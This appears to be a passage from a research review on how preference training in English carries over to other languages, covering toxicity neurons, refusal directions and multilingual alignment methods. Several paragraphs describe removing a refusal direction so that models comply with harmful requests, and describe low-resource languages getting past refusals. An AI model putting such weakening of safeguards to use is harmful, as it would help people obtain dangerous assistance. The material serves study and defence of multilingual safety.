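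When Li and colleagues increased the activity of four neurons connected with sexual content, harmless continuations of "I want to" became obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Reducing the activity of all 36 neurons lowered average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO on English pairs also reduced the activity of these neurons in every language, and the researchers conclude that this explains the transfer.

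The interventions show that damping these neurons is enough to reduce toxicity in many languages, but not how much of DPO's effect comes from that damping. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured this in English for four other models. They set selected neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO and left the rest unchanged. The table shows the percentage of DPO's toxicity reduction that this reproduced.

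| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons that DPO shifted away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9 | 121 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5 | 117 |

DPO made small changes to nearly all neurons. Slightly more than half shifted away from toxicity and the rest shifted towards it, which is why copying only the helpful shifts can outperform DPO. If mGPT works in the same way, its 36 neurons account for only part of the transfer. This is compatible with the shared-feature account, since the French calculation applies to any neuron, but the languages would then share a direction spread over much of the network rather than concentrated in a few neurons.

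### Matching translated sentences

If transfer depends on similar vectors, a measure of similarity should predict it. Li and colleagues measured similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts and their translations, computed a vector for each sentence at every layer of mGPT, and checked how often a translation's vector retrieved the correct English original. Retrieval accuracy, averaged over the layers, correlated at 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity after English DPO.

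A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between languages. With at most 17 languages, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.9. Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 7.1B showed similar patterns, but most of the internal analysis covers only mGPT. The toxicity classifier supports only fairly well-resourced languages, so the results do not show whether the test works for a language like Twi or Bodo.

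The correlation also can't distinguish between the possible causes of similarity. Romance and Germanic languages had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest drops in toxicity. The four languages with the smallest drops, including Korean and Czech, also had the least text in mGPT's pre-training data. Czech is a European language written in the Latin alphabet, yet its toxicity fell little, which suggests that the amount of text matters in its own right.

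### A shared signal for refusal

Refusals have a comparable internal signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, averaged a model's vectors over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

One study used translations of the same requests in 14 languages. When the refusal direction computed from English requests was removed from their vectors, several open models complied with harmful requests in the other languages too. Adding the direction made them refuse more. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

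However, the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Yoruba was the exception among the languages, because the models answered most harmful requests in it even before any intervention, and adding a refusal direction helped less. Wang and colleagues therefore claim universality only for languages in which a model already refuses reliably.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from four African languages. For each language $\ell$, they measured how far harmful prompts moved along the English refusal direction, compared with English itself:

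$$\text{retained}=100\times\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

A score of 100 means the signal is as strong in that language as in English. A negative score means harmful prompts lie further towards the harmless end than harmless prompts do. The table gives the scores for literal translations that native speakers corrected.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
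|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve scores are below 10; the exception is Swahili in Llama. When native speakers rewrote the prompts in locally natural language, the scores stayed low, with the same exception.

Oppong and colleagues argue that the models represent what the prompts mean but don't connect that meaning to refusal. Their main evidence is a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 between the literal and the rewritten prompts. But both sets of prompts are in the same language, so the similarity doesn't show that the model links either set to the English meaning. The calculation also subtracts the same average for harmless prompts from both sets, which by itself makes them look more alike.

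The models' replies cast further doubt on this reading. Qwen answered Twi questions in French, and Mistral produced strings of characters that were not Amharic words. The paper presents one Swahili reply as showing that Mistral clearly understood the prompt and then complied, but the native speaker's note on the same example describes limited understanding.

### Whether the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of languages. Most of the 14 languages in the universality study are well resourced, and its one clear exception, Yoruba, resembles the African languages that Oppong and colleagues tested. The choice of models can't explain the difference, since both studies include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

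Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran a more direct test in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested the same two models, plus Gemma 2 9B, on one set of prompts translated across 23 languages, including Swahili and Amharic. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages and scored prompts in the other languages along it. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance (0.5) in all of them. The models therefore had usable information about the harmfulness of many requests that they answered anyway.

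A model can score harmful prompts above harmless ones in every language and still fail to refuse them in some, because all its scores are lower in those languages. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt scores above 3. In English, harmful prompts score 5 and harmless ones 1, while in Swahili, harmful prompts score 2 and harmless ones −2. The model separates the two kinds of prompt in both languages, but refuses no harmful requests in Swahili. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Adding the harmfulness direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger amount of it than high-resource ones.

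The shift does not explain every failure. In Amharic, a classifier trained on Qwen's internal vectors recognised 83.6% of harmful prompts. Even with the direction added to these prompts, 52.1% of all harmful prompts were recognised by the classifier but not refused by Qwen.

These results are hard to reconcile with the retained scores. Both studies tested Swahili and Amharic in Llama and Qwen, and three of those four combinations have negative retained scores. If harmful prompts lay on the harmless side, the AUC would normally be below 0.5. The choice of prompts is a more likely reason for the discrepancy than the studies' use of different layers or Aziz and colleagues' pooling of ten languages to find their direction.

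Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from different datasets in different languages. The harmless Twi sentences, for example, came from a translation corpus, while the harmful prompts were questions from a safety benchmark. The difference between the averages therefore reflects topic and format as well as harm. Suppose harm adds the same vector in English and Twi, but an unrelated difference between the English datasets adds another vector three times as long. The retained score would be $1/(1+9)$, or 10%, even though the harm signal had transferred completely.

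Their estimate of how often the models refuse is probably too low as well. They calculated about a 1% chance that a reply would be, or start with, a phrase from a fixed list of refusals, which misses refusals worded differently. Aziz and colleagues had a language model judge whole replies, and it counted Llama as refusing 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen 22.9%, although it tended to overcount refusals and the two studies used different prompts.

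Both lines of work found that models refuse much less in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues' tests with parallel prompts suggest that the harm signal is more likely to be present but weaker or shifted than to be over 90% missing. They did not test Hausa or Twi, so the question remains open for those languages. All of these refusal studies examined finished models and did not apply DPO, so they show a way English training could affect behaviour in other languages but do not trace its effects.

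### What the account predicts

More pre-training text in a language should increase transfer, because it gives the model more opportunity to align that language with English. The four languages with the smallest drops in toxicity fit this prediction, and so does the lower rate of refusals in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

Similarity between languages should help transfer too. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) studied neurons that move text from a language's own region of the vector space into the shared region, and reported that these neurons are more language-specific the further a language is from English. But similarity is not decisive, since English refusal pairs worked better in Spanish than Portuguese pairs did, even though Portuguese is closer to Spanish.

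Transfer should also depend on the type of behaviour. A general tendency, such as avoiding insults, can use features in the shared middle layers, while a preference for a particular Japanese form of address depends on language-specific processing. Refusing takes more steps than avoiding toxic words, because the model has to detect the harm, produce a strong enough signal and then act on it. A decision to refuse could also carry over without the ability to express it in the user's language, which would fit the finding that some models refused German requests in English.

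However, more overlap between languages is not always better. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes mixed results from direct changes to neurons and argues that good transfer requires the model to keep languages distinct. If French and English prompts had identical vectors, the model would have no way to match its answer to the language of the prompt.

### Why transfer is uneven in the two directions

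In the experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, training on English refusal pairs worked far better in Latvian than training on Latvian pairs did in English. The simple calculation does not explain this difference, because the product $x_{\text{en}}\cdot x_{\text{lv}}$ is the same in either order. For the same $c$, a Latvian step should change English as much as an English step changes Latvian.

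Refusal directions also transfer unevenly between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the earlier set of languages. The English direction worked in all three, and the Belarusian one also transferred well. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably change refusals in any language tested, including English. Models seldom refuse in Bashkir or Tajik, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in those languages may reflect topic more than refusal.

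English may also act as a hub. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that models were safer in languages that shared more safety-related neurons with English. Suppose English refusals use 100 neurons and Latvian refusals use only 30 of those. Training in English then reaches all the neurons that Latvian uses, while training in Latvian reaches only 30 of the 100 that English uses. But the study counted only neurons shared with English, so it can't show whether another language could be an equally good hub.

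Another possibility is that training in English disturbs the model's existing representations least, as Hong and colleagues found for reward models. These explanations are compatible, and the Latvian result cannot separate them because Llama had seen far more English than Latvian in pre-training and its original refusals were also far more reliable in English.

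## Methods that carry preferences from one language to others

Training in English often changes a model's behaviour in other languages without any special method, but the effect is uneven and tends to be weakest in low-resource languages. Several methods try to strengthen it by using the model's behaviour in a language where it is already well aligned, usually English, to decide which answers training should favour in another language, or how strongly. Developers then need few or no judgements from speakers of that other language.

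These methods assume that the preferences a model learned in English are also right for speakers of other languages. This is easier to defend for refusing to help with a murder than for giving wedding advice, which depends more on culture. The main tests of these methods rarely check the assumption because their prompts are translated from English.

### Matching the English safety gap

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, began by measuring how strongly models favour safe answers in different languages. They took 100 English preference pairs on harmful requests, machine-translated them into five languages and calculated a "reward gap" for each pair:

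$$\mathrm{RG}=\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r\mid x)$$

Here $y_c$ is the safe response, $y_r$ is the unsafe one and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Unlike DPO's reward margin, the gap does not use a reference model, so it measures the model's current preference rather than how much training has changed it. Averaging over tokens also reduces the effect of differing token counts, which CAPO was meant to correct.

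The table gives each model's average gap, followed by its attack success rate in percent.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 / 9 | 2.32 / 0 | 1.87 / 13 |
| Chinese | 0.36 / 22 | 0.69 / 9 | 1.81 / 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 / 15 | 0.76 / 4 | 0.78 / 20 |
| Korean | 0.29 / 50 | 0.44 / 14 | 0.69 / 21 |
| Bengali | 0.04 / 55 | 0.42 / 24 | 0.14 / 69 |
| Swahili | 0.05 / 57 | 0.41 / 26 | 0.20 / 98 |

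A gap of 1.58 means a typical token of the safe answer is 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. At 0.05, the two are almost equally probable. Within each model, a larger gap nearly always went with a lower attack success rate. The gap is less useful for comparing models, since Qwen in English had a larger gap (1.87) than Gemma in Chinese (0.69) but was less safe.

Multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO) tries to give the other languages the same gap as English. Its first loss is

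$$\mathcal{L}_1=\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^{t}-\mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}})^2\big],$$

where $\mathrm{RG}^{t}$ is the gap in the target language under the model in training and $\mathrm{RG}^{\text{en}}$ is the gap for the same pair in English under the frozen reference model. With $\beta=1$, the setting for Llama, a Swahili pair with a gap of 0.05 and an English gap of 1.58 has a loss of 2.34. The loss reaches zero when the Swahili gap reaches 1.58, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Zhao and colleagues write that a model whose gap overshoots the English one will preserve or enlarge it, but minimising a squared difference would shrink it again.

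The second loss protects English:

$$\mathcal{L}_2=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h^{\text{en}}-h^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\big]$$

It penalises any change in $h^{\text{en}}$, the model's internal vector at the last token of an English prompt.

For training, each model wrote its own refusals to 100 harmful English prompts. The researchers paired these with unsafe responses from an existing dataset and machine-translated the pairs into six languages, for a total of 700 pairs including the English ones. They then compared MPO with eight other preference methods and supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The main test was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts translated by native speakers. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

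| Method | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| DPO | 6.3 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 9.5 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

The published averages are 31.9% for the original model, 14.7% for DPO and 6.0% for MPO, although MPO's six rates average 5.5%. MPO's advantage over DPO was greatest in Swahili, where DPO hardly helped. English improved too, even though its own gap was the target, which suggests that training on the other languages also affected English. Gemma was safer to begin with, and its average fell from 10.9% to 6.8% with MPO but only to 10.6% with DPO.

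These rates count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so any improvement may partly reflect fewer nonsensical replies. This matters most for Qwen in Swahili, where MPO reduced the rate only from 98.1% to 92.4%. Qwen scored about 2.3 out of 10 in Swahili on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, so many of the "successful" attacks on it probably produced nothing useful to an attacker. Matching the English gap cannot make a model refuse clearly in a language it can barely write.

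Zhao and colleagues also replaced each pair's English gap with a constant. When the constant was the English average of 1.58, the attack success rate was 5.1% and the average conversation score was 5.17, compared with 5.25 for MPO. They describe the constant's gains as limited, but these results differ little from MPO's. A constant of 2 lowered the attack success rate to 2.1% but also lowered the conversation score to 4.47. A constant of 0.1 raised the attack success rate to 56.9%, well above the original model's. The size of the target therefore seems to matter more than matching each pair's English gap.

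A poor teacher language does harm for the same reason. Using Bengali's small gaps as the target for Llama raised the average attack success rate to 58.2%, because the training weakened the model's preference for safe answers. Chinese was a better teacher than English for Qwen, which its developers had trained heavily in Chinese. The average rate was 30.3% with Chinese as the teacher and 35.6% with English.

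MPO barely changed scores for knowledge and conversation, and slightly improved mathematics. The second loss contributed to this, since the conversation score fell to 4.86 without it. But every MPO training pair rewards a refusal, as in RefusEU, which could lead the model to refuse too much. These tests might not detect that, because they contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Labelling answers with an English-tuned model

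MPO starts from pairs in which the better answer is already known. For general helpfulness, developers also need a way to choose the better answer. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the implicit reward of a model already trained with DPO in English to make that choice. Like CROCO, the method trains a model on its own responses, but it needs no separate reward model.

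They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tuned on English preference pairs and machine-translated 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model writes ten responses to every prompt in each language.
2. The implicit reward scores each response against the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to answer in the target language.
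3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair for the prompt in its own language, and the model trains on the pairs.

The score is

$$R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}-\alpha|y|,$$

where $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English prompt with its added instruction and $\alpha|y|$ is a penalty for length. Suppose English DPO raised the log-probability of one French answer from −200 to −180 and that of another from −200 to −195. At $\beta=0.1$, the first scores 2.0 and the second 0.5 before the length penalty. If they are equally long, the first ranks higher. The training loss is DPO's plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, which guards against the case where the margin grows while both responses become less likely.

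Using the English prompt made the labels more accurate. They matched GPT-4o's judgements 65% of the time, averaged over the four languages other than English. The rate was 56% when the reward used the prompt in its original language, and 47%, no better than guessing, when it used English translations of the responses. A separate reward model trained on human comparisons reached 62%, but with only 100 pairs per language, its difference from 65% could be due to chance. The English prompt probably helps because it keeps part of the input close to the data the implicit reward came from.

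The researchers tested the model on X-AlpacaEval, a translated set of open-ended prompts, and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The average win rate over the five languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4% after two rounds, but the answers also became a third longer. After a correction for length, the win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%, a gain less than half as large. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

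A separate run covered three languages in which the model was generally weaker. The uncorrected win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai and from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. The method can only choose among the model's own answers, so it helps little when all ten are poor.

The same model also writes and scores the answers, so a bias in its English reward can grow from one round to the next. Yang and colleagues limited this growth by always using the model from before English DPO as the scoring reference. When they used the previous round's model instead, answers became longer and the corrected win rate was 16.7%.

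### Ranking answers in two languages

An ordinary preference pair has both responses in the same language, so it doesn't teach a model which language to use. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, designed pairs that do. In their method, CLO, the chosen response to a Swahili prompt is in Swahili and the rejected one is the same answer in English. For the English version of the prompt, the labels are reversed. With $y_t$ for the target-language answer, the loss is

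$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLO}}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_t\mid x_t)+(1-\lambda)\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_t\succ y_{\text{en}}\mid x_t)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_{\text{en}}\succ y_t\mid x_{\text{en}})\big].$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the target-language answer. Because the two answers have the same content, the pairs contain no deliberate signal about quality.

The researchers tuned five base models on 6,400 English examples and their machine translations. With Llama 3 8B in Swahili, CLO had a win rate of 83.0% against supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with 65.4% for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The judge also considered whether the answer was in the right language, which CLO trains for.

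Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, added quality to the comparison. Their method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO), uses four responses to each target-language prompt and ranks them in this order:

$$y_c^{t}\succ y_c^{\text{en}}\succ y_r^{t}\succ y_r^{\text{en}}$$

For a Korean prompt, a good Korean answer comes first, then a good English one, a poor Korean one and a poor English one. The ranking loss covers all six pairs among them:

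$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{i\succ j}\Delta_{ij}\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

Here $s$ is a response's implicit reward. With a single pair and $\Delta = 1$, this is the DPO loss. The weight $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' hand-set values (9, 7, 5 and 4, from best to worst), multiplied by a factor that is larger when the responses are close together in the model's current ranking. The full loss weights the ranking term by 0.2 and supervised learning on the best answer by 0.8.

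The values 9, 7, 5 and 4 are meant to make quality count for more than language, but the closeness factor can undo this. If the model already ranks the four answers correctly, the weight is 0.74 for the good Korean answer against the good English one, but only 0.52 for it against the poor one.

Lee, Kim and colleagues translated 3,000 English preference pairs with GPT-5 and trained a separate model for each target language, using data in that language and English. They tested the models on English AlpacaEval prompts that GPT-4o had translated. The table gives length-corrected win rates against supervised fine-tuning alone.

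| Model and method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 60.2 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, CLO | 58.7 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 43.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, CRPO | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 55.7 | 56.0 | 51.5 | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| Mistral 7B, CLO | 55.2 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 35.2 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B, CRPO | 62.8 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 50.8 | 48.7 |

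A score below 50% means that adding preference training made the answers worse. DPO and CLO scored below 50% in Swahili and Bengali on both models. CRPO mostly avoided this, but it also scored below 50% in both languages on the older Llama 2 7B.

CLO beat DPO in its own paper but lost most of the comparisons here. The DPO baseline in the CLO paper was trained on pairs that contrasted languages, while the one here was trained on pairs that contrasted good and poor answers. CLO's earlier advantage is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with DPO on ordinary preference data.

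CRPO's ranking may also be wrong for some users. It places a good English answer above a poor Swahili one, which doesn't help someone who reads only Swahili. When the researchers swapped those two positions for Llama 3, the Swahili win rate rose from 61.9% to 67.4%, while the Chinese, Indonesian and Korean rates fell by about two points. They suggest that training the model more strongly to answer in the right language helps most in the languages where it is weakest.

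### Rewarding similarity to English answers

Two other methods choose answers by how closely they match what the model writes in English. *MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024) does this for mathematics. The model writes several solutions to a problem in Thai, for example, and one in English, which is not checked for correctness. A translation model calculates how probable the English solution is as a translation of each Thai one. DPO or PPO then trains the model to favour the Thai solutions with higher probabilities.

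Three rounds of DPO raised MathOctopus 7B's average accuracy over ten languages from 41.2% to 57.4% on MSVAMP, a translated set of word problems. On MGSM, another translated set, the average rose only from 39.5% to 41.6%, and English accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.6%. A stronger model based on Mistral 7B gained more on MGSM, from 58.0% to 67.3%, and also improved in English.

After training, MathOctopus solved 55.2% of the Thai problems in MSVAMP, more than the 46.4% of English problems it solved before training, so the gain cannot come entirely from other languages catching up with English. Agreement between two solutions may also be a sign that they are correct, since independent mistakes rarely match. That would work for arithmetic problems, which have one right answer, but not for questions where good answers differ between countries.

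Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, replaced the translation model with the language model's own internal vectors. Their method compares the middle-layer vector of each response with those of ten English responses to the same prompt, and the average cosine similarity is $r$. This makes use of the features that languages share in the middle layers. An English reply to a French prompt would also score well, however, so the method reduces the reward of responses in the wrong language:

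$$R(y)=r\cdot\sigma\big(\alpha(\phi-r)\big)$$

The quantity $\phi$, computed from the final layer, is the response's similarity to typical text in the target language minus its similarity to typical English text. Suppose a French response has $r=0.90$ and $\phi=0.2$, while an English one has $r=0.95$ and $\phi=-0.2$. At the published setting of $\alpha=0.5$, the French response scores 0.37 and the English one 0.34, so the French response is preferred despite its lower $r$.

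Without this correction, the model switched to answering in English. After two rounds, it answered at most 1.4% of Spanish, Russian, German and French prompts in the right language. With the correction, average language consistency in those four languages rose from 76% to 89%.

The researchers used the same starting model, prompts and main test as Yang and colleagues, so the results are directly comparable. The table shows length-corrected win rates after two rounds.

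| Method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.2 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | 21.2 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| LaCoMSA | 22.8 | 18.6 | 14.7 | 17.9 | 18.6 |

Tran and colleagues report an average of 19.1% for LaCoMSA and 18.2% for implicit rewarding, but LaCoMSA's five published scores average 18.5%. Outside English, both methods average 17.5%. On another Llama 3 model, their overall averages were 22.1% and 22.0%. The two methods are therefore about equally good on this test, even though implicit rewarding uses English preferences and LaCoMSA uses only similarity to English answers.

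Both gains may come partly from answering in the right language more often. The starting model answered only 71% of the Russian prompts in Russian, and a judge comparing its English reply with a Russian one would probably favour the Russian.

### Is English the right teacher?

Zhao and colleagues defend the assumption for safety by arguing that safety guidelines are universal principles that users everywhere must follow, citing the policies of OpenAI and Meta. Those policies are company requirements and don't show what people in different countries believe. Still, few people anywhere want a chatbot to help someone hire a killer, so copying English refusals of such requests seems reasonable.

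The argument is weaker for harms that depend on local knowledge. Translating English pairs into Bengali does not teach a model to recognise a Bengali slur with no English equivalent. Countries also differ on how openly a chatbot should discuss sex, religion or drugs, and a model that copied the English gap on those subjects would also copy English norms about how much to say. Zhao and colleagues leave differences in cultural values to future work.

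English judgements may often be good enough for everyday helpfulness, since the average preferences of people in five countries were close on everyday prompts. The same is not true of local custom. In the tests on Chinese culture, general-purpose pairs often lowered models' scores.

Suppose a user asks in Japanese what to give at a wedding. Guests in Japan usually give cash in a special envelope, but the model's English answers might recommend something from the couple's gift list. If one Japanese answer recommends cash and another recommends the gift list, LaCoMSA would tend to reward the second because its content is closer to the English answers. Implicit cross-lingual rewarding would judge both answers against an English question, and the instruction to answer in Japanese would be the only hint of where the wedding is. CRPO would rank the Japanese answers by a label on their English originals.

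Those English labels may not even reflect English speakers' preferences. Implicit cross-lingual rewarding, LaCoMSA and CRPO all depend, directly or through the starting model, on UltraFeedback, whose judgements come from AI. These methods therefore largely transfer one language model's ratings of answers to other languages.

The main tests are poorly suited to finding the problem:

| Method | What English supplies | Main test |
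|---|---|---|
| MPO | The target for the safety gap | English harmful requests, in native speakers' translations |
| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | The labels | English open-ended prompts, in translation |
| CLO | A contrast between languages | English open-ended prompts, in machine translation |
| CRPO | The labels and two of the four answers | English open-ended prompts, in machine translation |
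| MAPO | A solution to match | English mathematics problems, in translation |
| LaCoMSA | Answers to match | English open-ended prompts, in translation |

Translating test prompts matters least for mathematics, where the right answer stays the same, and for requests that are dangerous everywhere. For open-ended answers, it can hide a model's loss of knowledge about local customs, because the model's score may not fall if the prompts rarely ask about them. The judges are also language models, which may have the same English-centred preferences as the models they score.

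*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) measured how well alignment methods carry universal knowledge between languages and how well models still adapt their answers to local culture. The methods consistently improved knowledge transfer but made the models worse at adapting to local culture. Adjusting the model's activations, with separate changes in different layers for universal and local knowledge, improved the culturally specific answers without reducing transfer. Much of the local knowledge was therefore still in the model, although some was not recovered.

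## What adding languages does to those already aligned

A developer who adds Turkish to a model that already works well in English and German wants Turkish to improve without making the other two worse. The outcome may depend on whether the model trains on preference pairs in all three languages together (joint training) or finishes training on English and German before training on Turkish alone (sequential training). Experiments with multilingual preference pairs have tested joint training, but the evidence on sequential training comes mainly from other tasks and other kinds of training.

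### English in joint training

Dang and colleagues measured the change in English separately for each of their four sets of prompts. The table gives wins minus losses against the original model, in percentage points.

| Training prompts | English prompts | DPO | Online (RLOO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | 50,000 | +18.5 | +9.0 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | 10,000 | +22.0 | +25.0 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | about 2,200 | +8.0 | +16.0 |
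| 23 languages, 230,000 | 10,000 | +26.5 | +18.0 |

Under DPO, the English win rate fell by 7.5 points when 23 languages shared the 50,000 prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that DPO is prone to negative interference. A run on 2,200 English prompts alone would show how much of the fall came from having less English data, but the study did not include one.

The five-language and 23-language sets allow a fairer comparison, because both contain 10,000 English prompts. DPO gave an English margin of +22.0 with five languages and +26.5 with 23, so the 18 extra languages did no visible harm to English. The larger run also trained for longer, which may have helped.

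In the online runs, the margin was lower with 23 languages than with five. However, the 23-language run deteriorated early, and its best checkpoint came after half an epoch. By then the model had seen about 5,000 English prompts once, while the five-language model had seen 10,000 twice. Every online run that included other languages still did better in English than the English-only run.

Chance could explain several of these differences. With 200 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points if their errors are independent. The 7.5-point fall under DPO is only 1.5 times that standard error. Win rates can also be misleading when the number of ties changes. Moving from English alone to five languages lowered DPO's win rate from 52.0% to 50.5%, but its loss rate fell further, from 33.5% to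 28.5%.

### Why new pairs do not protect old languages

In sequential training, the DPO loss for Turkish uses only Turkish pairs. The reference model enters that loss only through the probabilities it gives to the Turkish responses, so the loss doesn't measure how far the model's German answers have moved. The same is true of RLHF when all its prompts are Turkish, because its KL penalty applies only to the responses to those prompts.

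German can still change because the two languages share parameters. Let $g_{\text{de}}$ and $g_{\text{tr}}$ be the gradients of the German and Turkish losses. After one Turkish training step of size $\eta$, the German loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{de}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{de}}\cdot g_{\text{tr}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{tr}}^{\top} H_{\text{de}}\, g_{\text{tr}},$$

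where $H_{\text{de}}$ describes the curvature of the German loss. If the gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative and Turkish training helps German. If they point in opposite directions, it hurts German. If they are at right angles, the first term is zero, but the second can still raise the German loss. In joint training, the next German batch can correct such a rise. In sequential training, the rises can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

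Evidence from supervised fine-tuning also favours joint training. *On Robust Incremental Learning over Many Multilingual Steps* (2022) describes an earlier comparison in which training on all languages together worked better than training on one after another. It is hard to find studies that add languages one at a time with DPO and then retest the model on the earlier languages.

### Sequential DPO on different objectives

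Bhandari and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but it added objectives rather than languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in two DPO stages on four English datasets, in both orders. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, here about 1% of the parameters.

The table shows how the second stage affected the objective the model had learned first. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one is higher than in the original model. The neutral level is 50%.

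| Dataset and order | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 0.93 | 0.71 | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.73 | 0.23 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2: verbose, then coherent | 4.05 | 3.78 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2: coherent, then verbose | 0.93 | 0.72 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
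| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 14.07 | 16.93 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.62 | 1.23 | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.20 | 15.11 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.33 | 13.11 | 82.4 | 84.1 |

When the two HH-RLHF objectives were trained in sequence, the first lost 24% of its margin in one order and 69% in the other. The objectives share fewer than 1% of their prompts, and the researchers found no pairs with opposite labels. Later training can therefore weaken an earlier preference without contradicting it. The same could happen with two languages, since their prompts differ and their labels need not conflict.

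On UltraFeedback, both objectives kept improving in the second stage. There was already a sign of this in the first stage, when training on instruction following alone raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%. On HH-RLHF, however, training on harmlessness alone lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%. A developer could check for similar effects between languages by training the original model on Turkish alone and testing it in German. English preference pairs have usually helped other languages or left them unchanged, so adding a language may be more like the UltraFeedback case, but this is a guess until it is tested directly.

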